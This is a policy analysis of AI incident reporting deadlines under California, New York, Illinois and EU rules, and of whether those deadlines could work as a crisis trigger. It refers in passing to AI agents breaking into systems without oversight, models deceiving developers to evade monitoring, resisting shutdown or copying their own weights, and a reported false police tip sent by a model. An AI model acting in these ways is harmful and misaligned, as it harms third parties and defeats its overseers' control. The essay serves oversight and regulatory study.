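# AI incident reporting deadlines and the speed of AI incidents

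## What the reporting deadlines require and what a crisis trigger would need

AI incident reporting deadlines legally limit how long a company may wait to tell a public authority that one of its AI systems played a part in a serious incident. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all adopted such deadlines since 2024, ranging from 24 hours to 15 days. If an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on its own) breaks into another company's computer systems on a Saturday morning and its developer notices on Monday, when must the developer tell the state?

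How soon the developer must report depends on the jurisdiction, what the agent did once inside, and which event starts the reporting period. In some versions of the case, the developer never has to report at all. This matters if governments want to use the reports as a crisis trigger, meaning a defined event that obliges an authority to begin emergency coordination. People disagree about whether the current deadlines would work for that purpose. Some think a developer needs days to find out what happened, and that a deadline of days suits the purpose of these laws. Others think reports must come within hours because an AI incident can be over in hours. Still others think the length of the period matters less than the developer's power to decide when it begins.

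### From onset to government action

Onset is the moment the harmful or unauthorised event begins. Four intervals separate onset from a government's first response.

The first step is detection, when someone at the developer or outside it notices that something is wrong. In the example, this takes two days because the agent worked over a weekend. Good monitoring shortens this delay, but none of the reporting deadlines limits it.

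The next step is determination, when the developer concludes that what it detected meets the legal definition of a reportable incident. Engineers have to reconstruct what the agent did, and lawyers have to check that account against the statute. This can take a week even if the developer detected the intrusion in a minute.

Filing time is the time between the start event and the report. The start event is whatever a law counts from, which may be discovery, awareness, determination or reasonable belief. If the start event comes before determination, the developer has to finish its analysis within the filing time. A developer's reporting deadline limits only filing time, not the other three intervals.

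Last, an official at the authority has to read the report, judge it, perhaps pass it to another agency, and decide what to do. A law can set a separate deadline for these steps, as the EU AI Act does in one of its reporting rules.

Where a law counts from determination, the whole delay is a plain sum:

delay = detection time + determination time + filing time + response time

In the example, the intrusion begins at 9:00 on Saturday, the developer detects it at 9:00 on Monday, and its lawyers reach a determination at 9:00 on Thursday. A 72-hour limit counted from determination expires at 9:00 on Sunday, eight days after onset, and filing time accounts for only three of those days. If the developer had enough facts for a reasonable belief on Tuesday morning, a 72-hour limit counted from that moment expires on Friday, six days after onset. A 15-day limit expires 17 days after onset if Monday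 was the day of discovery, and 20 days after onset if Thursday was. Cutting a 72-hour limit to 24 hours would bring the latest lawful report forward by two days, as would detecting the intrusion on Saturday with no change in the law.

### The rules

California was the first state to act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. It applies to every frontier developer, meaning a company that has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Its reporting rules took effect on 1 January 2026 (CalMatters, 2025).

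New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, borrows most of California's definitions but sets a 72-hour deadline instead of California's 15 days. Illinois came third when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026.

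The EU AI Act contains two separate reporting duties. Article 73 covers "high-risk" AI systems, mainly those for listed uses such as recruitment, education or border control and those that serve as safety parts of regulated products. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must report. activeMind.legal's *Article 73* reproduces the original wording. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, belongs to this class. Article 55 sets no deadline in days. Those deadlines are in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document of July 2025 that providers can sign to show compliance.

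| Rule | Start event | Deadline | Recipient | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, general rule | Developer discovers the critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 53, imminent harm | Developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency | 1 January 2026 |
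| New York RAISE Act, general rule | Developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, imminent harm | As in California | 24 hours | As in California | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, general rule | Developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred | 72 hours | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General | 1 January 2027 |
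| Illinois SB 315, imminent harm | As in California | 24 hours | As in California | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, general rule | Provider or, where applicable, deployer becomes aware of the serious incident | Immediately on a causal link or its reasonable likelihood; 15 days at most | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred; the EU AI Office for some systems | Probably 2 December 2027 at the earliest (see below) |
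| Article 73, death of a person | As above | Immediately on suspicion of a causal link; 10 days at most | As above | As above |
| Article 73, critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | As above | Immediately; 2 days at most | As above | As above |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | None specified | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
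| Code of Practice under Article 55 | Signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident | 2 days (critical infrastructure), 5 days (serious cybersecurity breach), 10 days (death), 15 days (other serious harm) | AI Office | Voluntary, alongside Article 55 |

Each deadline also depends on the event that starts the count. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill gave the period as 15 days "of the incident", but the enacted text counts from discovery. If an intrusion stays hidden for a month, the deadline therefore falls a month later. The California law does not define "discover". New York joins its two start events with "or" and has no rule for when they fall on different days. Illinois dropped determination and kept only reasonable belief, so the count depends on what the developer knew rather than on what it had formally concluded. How far a developer can stretch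 any of these wordings is a separate dispute.

In Europe, by contrast, the 15, 10 and 2 days in Article 73 are outer limits on a duty to report immediately. A provider that establishes a probable causal link on the second day must report then, not wait until the fifteenth. The count can also start when the deployer, the organisation using the system, such as a hospital or an employer, learns of the incident, even if the provider doesn't yet know. Under the American acts, the count starts only when the developer knows.

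The general deadlines and the 24-hour imminent-harm rule can apply to the same event. Wiley Rein read the New York act to mean that a developer that alerts the police within 24 hours must still report to the state office within 72 hours. How the 24-hour rule would work in practice depends on when a developer can recognise that the danger is imminent.

### What a report contains and what happens to it

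The California and New York report forms have only four fields: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a brief plain description, and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of a model. Illinois provides the same form and requires the first three items. The reasons field makes the form harder to use for an early alert, because a developer can fill it in only after at least a provisional legal analysis.

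All three states allow, but do not require, a developer to amend its report when it learns more. A developer can therefore report in stages, sending a short first alert and then fuller reports as it establishes the facts. Article 73 also allows a provider to file an incomplete initial report if necessary to meet the deadline, but requires a complete report afterward. The Code of Practice has the most developed sequence, in which a signatory updates the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved and files a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

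Members of the public may also use the state forms. In the weekend example, the company whose systems the agent entered could report the incident, though none of the three acts requires it to. The agencies must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public, so the arrangement is weak for cases in which the victim notices first.

New York and Illinois enforce the reporting duty with civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller companies that train frontier models have the same duty to report but do not face these fines.

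The state acts set no deadline for the authority to act on a report once it receives one. The California section, reproduced in full by the legal database Counsel Stack, allows the Office of Emergency Services to pass reports to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, and requires an annual anonymised summary from 1 January 2027. New York's summaries begin in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Article 73 is stricter. It gives a market surveillance authority, which enforces product safety rules, seven days from notification to take appropriate measures, and it requires national authorities to notify the European Commission of any serious incident immediately. The provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes until it has told the authorities, so a provider that wants to change a faulty system quickly has a reason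 to report early.

### Which dates are firm

California's effective date has passed. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) and the National Law Review (2026) both give 1 January 2027 as the Illinois act's effective date, and the National Law Review adds that many substantive duties begin only in 2028. The 2028 date applies to published safety frameworks and independent audits. The section on incident reports has no later date, so the 72-hour and 24-hour rules apply from 1 January 2027.

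Federal policy could still affect all three acts. Each lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of its own. President Trump has also directed federal agencies by executive order to challenge state AI laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the New York and California laws as possible prime targets.

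The status of Article 73 is less clear. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and which entered into force on 27 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. The Act's original general application date was 2 August 2026.

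The delay to the high-risk rules probably means that no provider owes an Article 73 report before 2 December 2027. Article 73 is outside the chapter with the main high-risk duties, among the provisions on monitoring after sale. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* still lists 2 August 2026 as the date for provisions of the Act not yet applicable, so one could argue that Article 73 has formally applied since then. But the article binds only providers of high-risk systems, and there are hardly any systems for it to cover until the high-risk rules apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* (2026) also classes the monitoring requirement for high-risk systems as in force with a grace period. The 2027 date is inferred from the dates of the surrounding rules, and a lawyer with a live incident should not rely on it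 without checking the consolidated text.

The Omnibus also changed who receives some of the reports. The AI Office, the European Commission unit that oversees general-purpose models, now alone supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Serious incident reports about these systems go to that office (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). A frontier developer that sells a high-risk product built on its own model would report to one European office instead of up to 27 national authorities.

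The European Commission was due to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It missed that deadline, published a draft for consultation in September, and later that year still listed the guidance as under preparation. No final version had been found by early October 2026, so the draft's interpretations remain provisional.

Article 55 has the firmest start date of the European reporting duties. It has applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus postponement covers high-risk systems, not general-purpose models. For a frontier developer in October 2026, the European deadlines that matter in practice are therefore those in the Code of Practice, which bind the developer only if it has signed. A provider that has not signed must still report "without undue delay", which a regulator can enforce but which gives an engineer on duty no specific deadline.

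### What counts as an incident

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in almost identical words. It is any one of these:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training sets), alters them or takes them without authorisation, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
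- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Behaviour inside a test designed to provoke such deception does not count.

"Catastrophic risk" is defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer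 or user. Property includes intangible property, so stolen data or software might count towards the $1 billion. New York and Illinois exclude a fall in the value of a company's shares.

The AI agent in the weekend intrusion breaks into another company's systems with no human oversight, which is a cyberattack of the kind described in the definition of catastrophic risk. Yet if nobody is hurt and the damage comes to $5 million, the developer probably has nothing to report under the injury parts or the catastrophic-harm part. The deception part might still apply if the agent hid its activity from its developer and the concealment showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. If the agent made no effort to hide, the state acts probably don't require a report.

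California law defines the term a second time in its whistleblower provisions, which protect employees. As FindLaw prints it, that definition is wider. It applies to any foundation model (the wider class of broadly trained, general-purpose models) and includes property damage that results from stolen or altered weights. The developer's duty to report uses the narrower definition.

A serious incident under the EU AI Act is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, and so is unlawful discrimination by a hiring system. The definition sets no minimum such as 50 victims or a billion dollars in damage. For some products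 with equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, such as medical devices, Article 73 covers only the fundamental-rights breaches.

The EU definition thus includes far milder harms than the American one, but one of the four results must already have happened. It therefore excludes near misses, which are events that could have caused an incident or harm but did not. The American definition also excludes them unless the deception part applies. The Code of Practice comes closest to the weekend case with its five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, which expressly include cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights to a place outside its developer's control. If the five days were counted from Monday, the first report would be due by Saturday, a week after the agent broke in.

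### What a crisis trigger would have to do

None of these laws contains a crisis trigger in the sense used here. State agencies must review the reports they receive, but no state provision requires them to convene anyone or warn other possible victims. The seven-day duty in Article 73 comes closer, but it requires product-safety measures.

The two legislatures stated different purposes for reporting. California's found that timely reporting enables the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge. New York's reused most of that sentence but shortened the quoted phrase to "monitor effectively". Findings create no duties, and the shorter wording may be a drafting choice of little significance. Still, it is fair to judge California's rules by whether they support a response, because the Legislature gave that as a reason for them. It is more reasonable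 to judge New York's as a tool of oversight.

A crisis trigger has to be an event that occurs while there is still harm to prevent. Most of the American definition does not meet this requirement because it requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe to have happened already. The exception is the part on deception, since a model can deceive its developer long before anyone is harmed. But the first signs of a serious incident resemble many harmless faults, and officials would soon learn to ignore a trigger that fired at every stray network connection.

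The event also has to be observable, so that an engineer on a night shift can recognise it from logs and alerts without first reaching a legal conclusion. "The agent has used login details that belong to another company" meets that standard, but "materially increased catastrophic risk" does not, because it is a judgement about what might follow. It also helps if people outside the developer can see the event, so that the alert does not depend only on the party with the most to lose from raising it.

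A crisis trigger must leave little room for delay between the event and the duty to report, because even a one-hour deadline does little good if the hour could start on any of several days. A practical test is whether two honest people with the same records would put the start event at the same hour. They would probably agree on when a security team cut off an agent's network access, but they could easily differ by days on when the team had "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief", and by longer on when the company made its determination.

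Finally, the alert has to reach someone who has the legal powers and technical understanding to act, and who is on duty when it arrives. An alert sent on Saturday evening but not read until Monday morning loses most of the benefit of being sent quickly. In California and Illinois, general reports go to emergency management agencies, which normally coordinate other bodies in a disaster. New York's go to a financial regulator, which has long experience of supervising cybersecurity but would have to pass an emergency on. The RAISE Act lets the regulator decide whether to do so. Under the imminent-harm rule, the developer has to work out which authority is "appropriate", possibly at night and while the incident is still in progress.

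## The case for deadlines of several days

The reporting laws lack most of what a crisis trigger needs, but defenders of the present deadlines can reply that the laws have a different purpose. On this view, a developer reports to a public office so that officials can learn what went wrong, oversee the company and hold it to account. Accuracy matters more than speed for these purposes, and a report on the tenth day is about as useful as one on the first. An emergency requires people who can act within the hour, so a state that wants early warning should build a separate channel for it and leave the reporting deadline unchanged.

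### Sharing, reporting and responding

The developers' own trade body has set out the distinction behind this view most fully. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) is a policy brief of 12 May from a group whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It separates three activities that people often treat as one:

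- Information sharing is a continuing, mostly voluntary exchange of findings about threats and weaknesses, usually before anything has gone wrong. It depends on trust, because a company that expects a fine will stop talking.
- Incident reporting is a formal notice that a company sends to an authority after a defined event, normally because the law requires it. Its purpose is awareness and oversight.
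- Incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it as it unfolds. The developer's technical, legal and security teams usually lead it.

The Frontier Model Forum warns against confusing mandatory incident reporting with informal information sharing or emergency response. If legislators extend a reporting duty to every early warning sign, officials may receive so many reports that they miss the serious ones. If something a company says informally can trigger a legal duty to report, the company will share less. Legislators who pass a reporting mandate may also assume they have created the capacity to respond, even though they have hired nobody and written no emergency procedures. The Forum also objects to deadlines that assume the developer has already found the root cause or measured the full impact. It argues that such deadlines lead to premature and unreliable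 reports or put unrealistic burdens on the people who write them.

The Forum represents companies that would have to file these reports and that benefit from longer deadlines and narrower definitions. It offers no data for its claims about haste. The distinction is still sound, because a police officer trying to stop an attack and an analyst comparing fifty past attacks need different information at different times.

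But the distinction doesn't tell a legislature how long a deadline should be. The Frontier Model Forum itself says that outsiders may join the response in serious cases, including the government agencies a developer coordinates with under its reporting obligations. If an agency gets involved only when it receives a report, a developer that reports on the fifteenth day delays the agency's involvement until then. The Forum's warning about deadlines applies to rules that require a finished analysis, and is a weak objection to a rule that requires only what the developer has seen so far.

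### What each purpose requires

Research on other industries gives some support to the case for deadlines of several days. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation, pesticides and healthcare. They describe a reporting system by seven design choices, such as who submits reports, who receives them and whether the law requires them, but filing time is not among the seven. The first choice is the system's goal, which can be safety learning or accountability. They found that a single system rarely serves both goals because they call for opposite designs.

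A reporting system meant for learning needs a low reporting threshold, because most safety incidents hurt nobody. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. The system's operators have to persuade people to report near misses, usually by making reports voluntary and promising not to punish those who file them. The standard example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots and other aviation workers have sent more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it because NASA does not regulate airlines, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator may not use the reports for enforcement. The design is hard to copy. When the railway regulator set up a similar programme, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined.

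Accountability requires a higher threshold, a legal duty and a definition that companies cannot evade. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of US laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. The laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because they deterred careless practices. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that required reporting in such cases, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

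These results are the best evidence here that a report can help even if it arrives after the emergency is over. Deterrence affects future breaches, so it matters little whether officials learn of the last one on day two or day ten. However, the figures measure the effects of having a reporting duty and of how widely it applies, but they don't compare different deadlines.

The three state AI acts follow the accountability pattern, with a legal duty, a very high threshold and fines for large companies. They are much less suited to learning, because they exclude nearly all near misses. A longer deadline might improve each report, but officials can't learn much from a handful of reports a year.

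For severe AI incidents, Wei and Heim suggest that a phased mandate may be appropriate, in which a developer reports shortly after discovery and adds details and findings later. The first report would let the government decide whether it needs to respond while the developer keeps investigating. Wei and Heim exclude emergencies and crises from their discussion, so their framework cannot be used to settle whether a reporting system should also serve as an emergency warning system.

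### What California's 15 days were for

California's reporting rule grew out of the work of an expert group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing a stricter AI bill in 2024. The group recommended "adverse event reporting", modelled on systems such as those for medical complications, to build up evidence about how AI causes harm. In the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 16 July, committee staff adopted that reasoning but described a more ambitious aim, which was to help people identify and mitigate potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes". Their discussion of the reporting rule does not explain why the deadline is 15 days.

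At that stage the reports were to go to the Attorney General. Staff noted that New York's bill allowed only 72 hours, and they asked whether an effective response required prompt reporting and whether the Attorney General was the right official to respond quickly to an imminent threat. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to add the 24-hour imminent-harm rule. In the staff's example, a developer that detects that its model has helped someone develop a bioweapon would alert law enforcement first and still have 15 days to file the general report. Legislators saw that 15 days was too slow for an emergency, but they added a separate rule for emergencies instead of shortening the general deadline, which is the strongest legislative evidence for deadlines of several days.

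By the committee's next hearing, on 11 September, the general reports were to go to the Office of Emergency Services instead. That office coordinates the state's response to disasters, which suggests that legislators expected someone to act on the reports. If they had wanted only a record or evidence for penalties, the natural recipient would have been the Attorney General, who was still to receive employees' whistleblower reports.

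The change is weaker evidence than it looks. Neither committee analysis explains it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), prepared for the September hearing, repeats the staff's earlier remark that law enforcement could respond quickly in ways the Attorney General might not, but with the Office of Emergency Services in place of the Attorney General. Staff evidently did not think that office was designed to respond quickly either.

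Other motives would explain the change equally well. Amendments before the September hearing also required large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, every three months by default. Legislators may have wanted one office to hold both the summaries and the incident reports. They may also have wanted to keep the incident reports away from the prosecutor, because companies tend to trust a recipient that cannot punish them, as Wei and Heim note.

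Meanwhile, legislators made the reports less useful as warnings. The July text required a report of any unauthorised access to a model's weights, or any loss of control that damaged property, even if nobody was hurt. The committee's amendments would also have required a report when a model first reached a danger threshold that its developer had set. By September the Legislature had dropped the threshold reports and limited the other two categories to cases of death or bodily injury. Legislators most likely wanted the emergency agency to know about serious incidents but expected the police to deal with the urgent ones.

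### The costs of haste

An early report can give the authority a wrong explanation. Suppose the engineers in the weekend example report on Monday afternoon that a human intruder hijacked their agent, then find on Thursday that the agent acted alone. By then the authority has spent three days looking for a person who doesn't exist. Mistakes like this are plausible because, as Wei and Heim observe, methods for investigating AI incidents are still immature. The California Chamber of Commerce and allied technology trade groups argued that a developer might not know all the facts even after 15 days.

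The law does not require a developer to have all the facts when it reports. The state forms are short, and a developer may amend its report later, as companies in several other fields already do under staged reporting rules. A careful first report would separate events recorded in the logs (for example, the agent used another company's login details at 9:00 on Saturday) from any theory about why they happened. Officials may act on the first report, and an amendment cannot undo those actions, so the first report has to mark clearly what is still a guess.

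Developers also worry that a mistake in a report could hurt them in court. The September text of the California bill banned false statements about catastrophic risk but exempted those that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. That exemption would help a developer accused under the act, but it might not help in a private lawsuit. Wei and Heim list the use of incident reports in court as an issue for legislators to consider, and warn that companies that fear litigation may deliberately keep fewer records. Legal protection for honest first reports would address this fear more directly than a longer deadline would.

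A short deadline can divert responders to paperwork. The few people who understand an incident are often the ones trying to stop it, and the developer's lawyers will want to question them before anything goes to a regulator. The trade groups also complained that a developer could be fined $1 million for what might be a paperwork error. That risk gives developers a reason to spend expert time on the form. A four-field report should still not take long, and most of the burden comes from the number of reports. From January 2027, a developer could owe reports on the same incident to four state offices, as well as to the EU's AI Office if it has signed the Code of Practice.

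Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements across 22 US federal agencies, some of them duplicates. A longer deadline helps by letting the developer contain the incident before making these filings, but a single contact point would remove most of them. For example, the US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes one report of an oil spill, railway accident or other incident and passes it to the agencies concerned.

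An early report may describe a weakness that the developer hasn't yet fixed, which other attackers can use if the report leaks. The trade groups raised this danger about the quarterly risk summaries rather than incident reports, but it applies to both. California exempts incident reports from public records requests. The July draft justified this partly by saying that publicity could "compromise the response to an incident", so the drafters evidently expected some reports to arrive during a response. Officials who pass reports on must also weigh the risks to cybersecurity and national security. These rules don't protect a report from someone who breaks into the state's systems. The best precaution is to leave the technical details out of the first alert, since an official can decide whom to call without knowing exactly how the agent got in.

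One argument for longer deadlines is that short ones could swamp authorities with trivial reports. The Frontier Model Forum blames broad definitions for this problem, and Wei and Heim agree that a threshold can be so low that reports overwhelm the system. Both points concern what counts as an incident, not how soon a developer must report it. A short deadline can still add to the volume, because a developer with 15 days can rule out a false alarm before reporting, while a developer with one day may report just in case. Under the present state definitions, a shorter deadline would probably produce few extra reports, because few faults look even briefly like an event that has killed someone or done a billion dollars' worth of damage. If a state extended its rules to near misses, there could be many extra reports. Wei and Heim cite a healthcare estimate that near misses may be up to 300 times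 as common as harmful events.

### The separate emergency channel

Much of the case against rushed reporting doesn't apply to a short first alert, so the case for allowing several days is much stronger for the full report than for the first notice. That case also depends on a separate emergency channel, which is only partly in place so far.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends voluntary sharing of information about near misses and early warning signs. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and the Forum credits the exchange with concrete safety and security improvements at member companies. In May 2026, only members took part, and the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments. A developer's warning could therefore reach its five main competitors through this system without reaching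 any public official.

Reports under the imminent-harm rule do go to public officials, but the rule probably would not cover the weekend intrusion, because nobody is in physical danger. The Frontier Model Forum advises governments to develop their capacity to respond alongside reporting obligations. The three states have created the obligations, but none of their acts requires an agency to have anyone ready to respond.

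## The case for reporting within hours or at once

People who want faster reports accept that the states have no staff standing by to receive them, but see little point in staffing an emergency desk if reports may arrive 15 days after the developer learns of an incident. A separate emergency channel doesn't fully solve this, because a developer will use it only after recognising an emergency. If developers reported every serious incident within hours, an official could judge whether it was an emergency, perhaps with knowledge of other incidents unknown to the developer.

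### What an authority loses by waiting

Suppose the agent in the weekend example got into the company's systems through a flaw in a widely used file-transfer program. The developer can switch off the agent and call the company, but has no list of the other organisations that run the program. A government cybersecurity agency can warn them, publicly if necessary. Until it does, anyone else who finds the flaw can use it against them, including another agent built on the same model.

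The time for such a warning may be short. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that the gap between the detection of a software vulnerability and its exploitation had shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. A 72-hour deadline is about seven times as long as that, and a 15-day deadline is 36 times as long. The figure comes from a minister arguing for new laws, and one number can't describe every vulnerability. But if it is even roughly right, a 24-hour deadline is also too slow.

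Delay also leads to lost evidence. The developer's logs show what its agent sent, but the victim's logs may be the only record of what the agent reached, and many organisations delete such logs after a few weeks or months. An official who hears early can ask the victim and its hosting company to keep them. Sometimes the victim doesn't know that there is anything to investigate. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October, so the police had an invented report of a killing for more than two months.

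Only a central authority can connect incidents at different companies. If agents from two developers probe the same bank in the same week, each developer sees one odd event. Under a 15-day rule, the second report may arrive two weeks after the first, and nobody can see the pattern until then.

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) describes three emergencies that give a rough idea of how quickly governments have had to act. US authorities closed the country's airspace within about an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center. The Soviet authorities evacuated the town nearest Chernobyl after 36 hours, and Pennsylvania's governor announced a partial evacuation about 56 hours after the Three Mile Island accident. A report at the end of a 72-hour limit would have come too late for all three decisions. An intrusion by an AI agent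 is much harder for outsiders to see than the World Trade Center attack was, so an authority depends more on the developer to report it.

### A 24-hour regime, step by step

Alejandro Ortega works at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. His paper proposes a legally mandated reporting system confined to extreme threats to national security, such as attacks on infrastructure, biological weapons and loss of control. It would work as follows:

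1. Before releasing a frontier system to the public, the provider writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat. Broad claims rest on narrower ones, and those rest on evidence. For example, a trial might show that novices are no better at finding software vulnerabilities with the system than without it.
2. After release, the provider treats any event that weakens a claim in the document as an incident, even if nobody has come to harm.
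3. The provider notifies a government agency "immediately and no later than 24 hours" after it discovers an incident. It calls an emergency line that is open day and night, or sends a short form to an address that officials monitor at all hours. It describes what happened, the effects and what it has done so far.
4. Where necessary, the agency coordinates containment. After an attack on the electricity grid, it might bring together grid companies and other agencies to restore power.
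5. Once the immediate threat has passed, the agency may investigate the cause. It can demand documents, extensive access for testing the system and some access to the model's internal workings.
6. The agency can then order all relevant providers to change their safety and security procedures.

Ortega illustrates the steps with an invented attack. A provider discovers that someone has used its system to write convincing fraudulent emails to electricity grid employees, presumably to take the grid down. The provider's national security case had claimed that users could not get around the system's safeguards. The emails weaken that claim, so the provider has an incident. Six hours later, it calls the agency with a description of the attack, details of the attacker and a list of the access it has already blocked. The agency warns the grid company, checks that the attack has not yet happened and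 passes the attacker's details to law enforcement. Twenty days after the first report, the agency begins to investigate the cause. It finds a new way to defeat the filter on the system's inputs and outputs, and requires providers to test for that method before releasing a system.

For a crisis trigger, the first two steps are as important as the 24 hours, because the provider does much of the work of deciding what qualifies before anything goes wrong. Ortega contrasts this with a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" death, disruption of critical infrastructure and other listed harms. To apply that definition, night-shift staff might have to judge what a flood of internet traffic would do to a water treatment plant, with no water expert on call. Under Ortega's scheme, they would compare the event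 with a claim the company wrote down months earlier. His notification also lacks the states' field for the reasons an incident qualifies.

The scheme gives providers a reason to claim as little as possible, since each claim creates new ways to have an incident. Ortega suggests that the agency review the documents before release and insist on certain broad claims. But almost any misuse might weaken a claim as broad as "this system poses no unacceptable cyber risk". He leaves open how much evidence a provider needs before it must report, how actively it must look for incidents, and whether the agency would have the technical staff to investigate them.

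More seriously, the proposal covers only systems already released to the public, although Ortega notes that national security cases could in principle include internal use. Several of the incidents Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 happened while it was testing its models. The evidence for the scheme is also mostly analogy. Ortega shows that nuclear power, aviation and biological research have comparable rules, which suggests that 24-hour notice is practical, but does not show that faster notice reduced harm.

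### What legislatures and governments have asked for

Of the recent moves towards faster reporting, only New York's and Illinois's are binding, and neither applies until 2027. New York's bill already contained the 72-hour deadline in July 2025, before California's law existed, so it was not a response to California's longer deadline failing. New York kept 72 hours when it rewrote its act, and Illinois then chose the same deadline. These choices show that legislators in both states considered three days workable, but they had no experience of how either 72 hours or California's deadline worked in practice.

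Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026 (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). Under the bill, the Department of Commerce would decide which models are capable enough to pose significant risks. Developers of those models would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it, and could add to their first report later. Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders and committee chairs of the most serious incidents within 48 hours. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes these terms and quotes Moran as saying that the government would have the information "to act quickly".

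Moran's bill allows seven days, more than twice New York's limit, but it covers many more events. A developer would have to report a model that tried to resist shutdown, a theft of model weights, or a capability that could enable attacks on critical infrastructure, whether or not anyone was hurt. In the weekend example, New York's rule would probably produce no report. If the intrusion counted as dangerous activity under Moran's bill, Commerce would receive a report by the following Monday, nine days after onset. Congress could be told two days later, if the 48 hours run from the report and the case is serious enough.

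Commerce would also need powers to act on what it learned. Another House bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Passing both bills would give Commerce the report and a power to act on it. But in mid-September the House had one week left before a break that would last until after the midterm elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsor has to reintroduce it.

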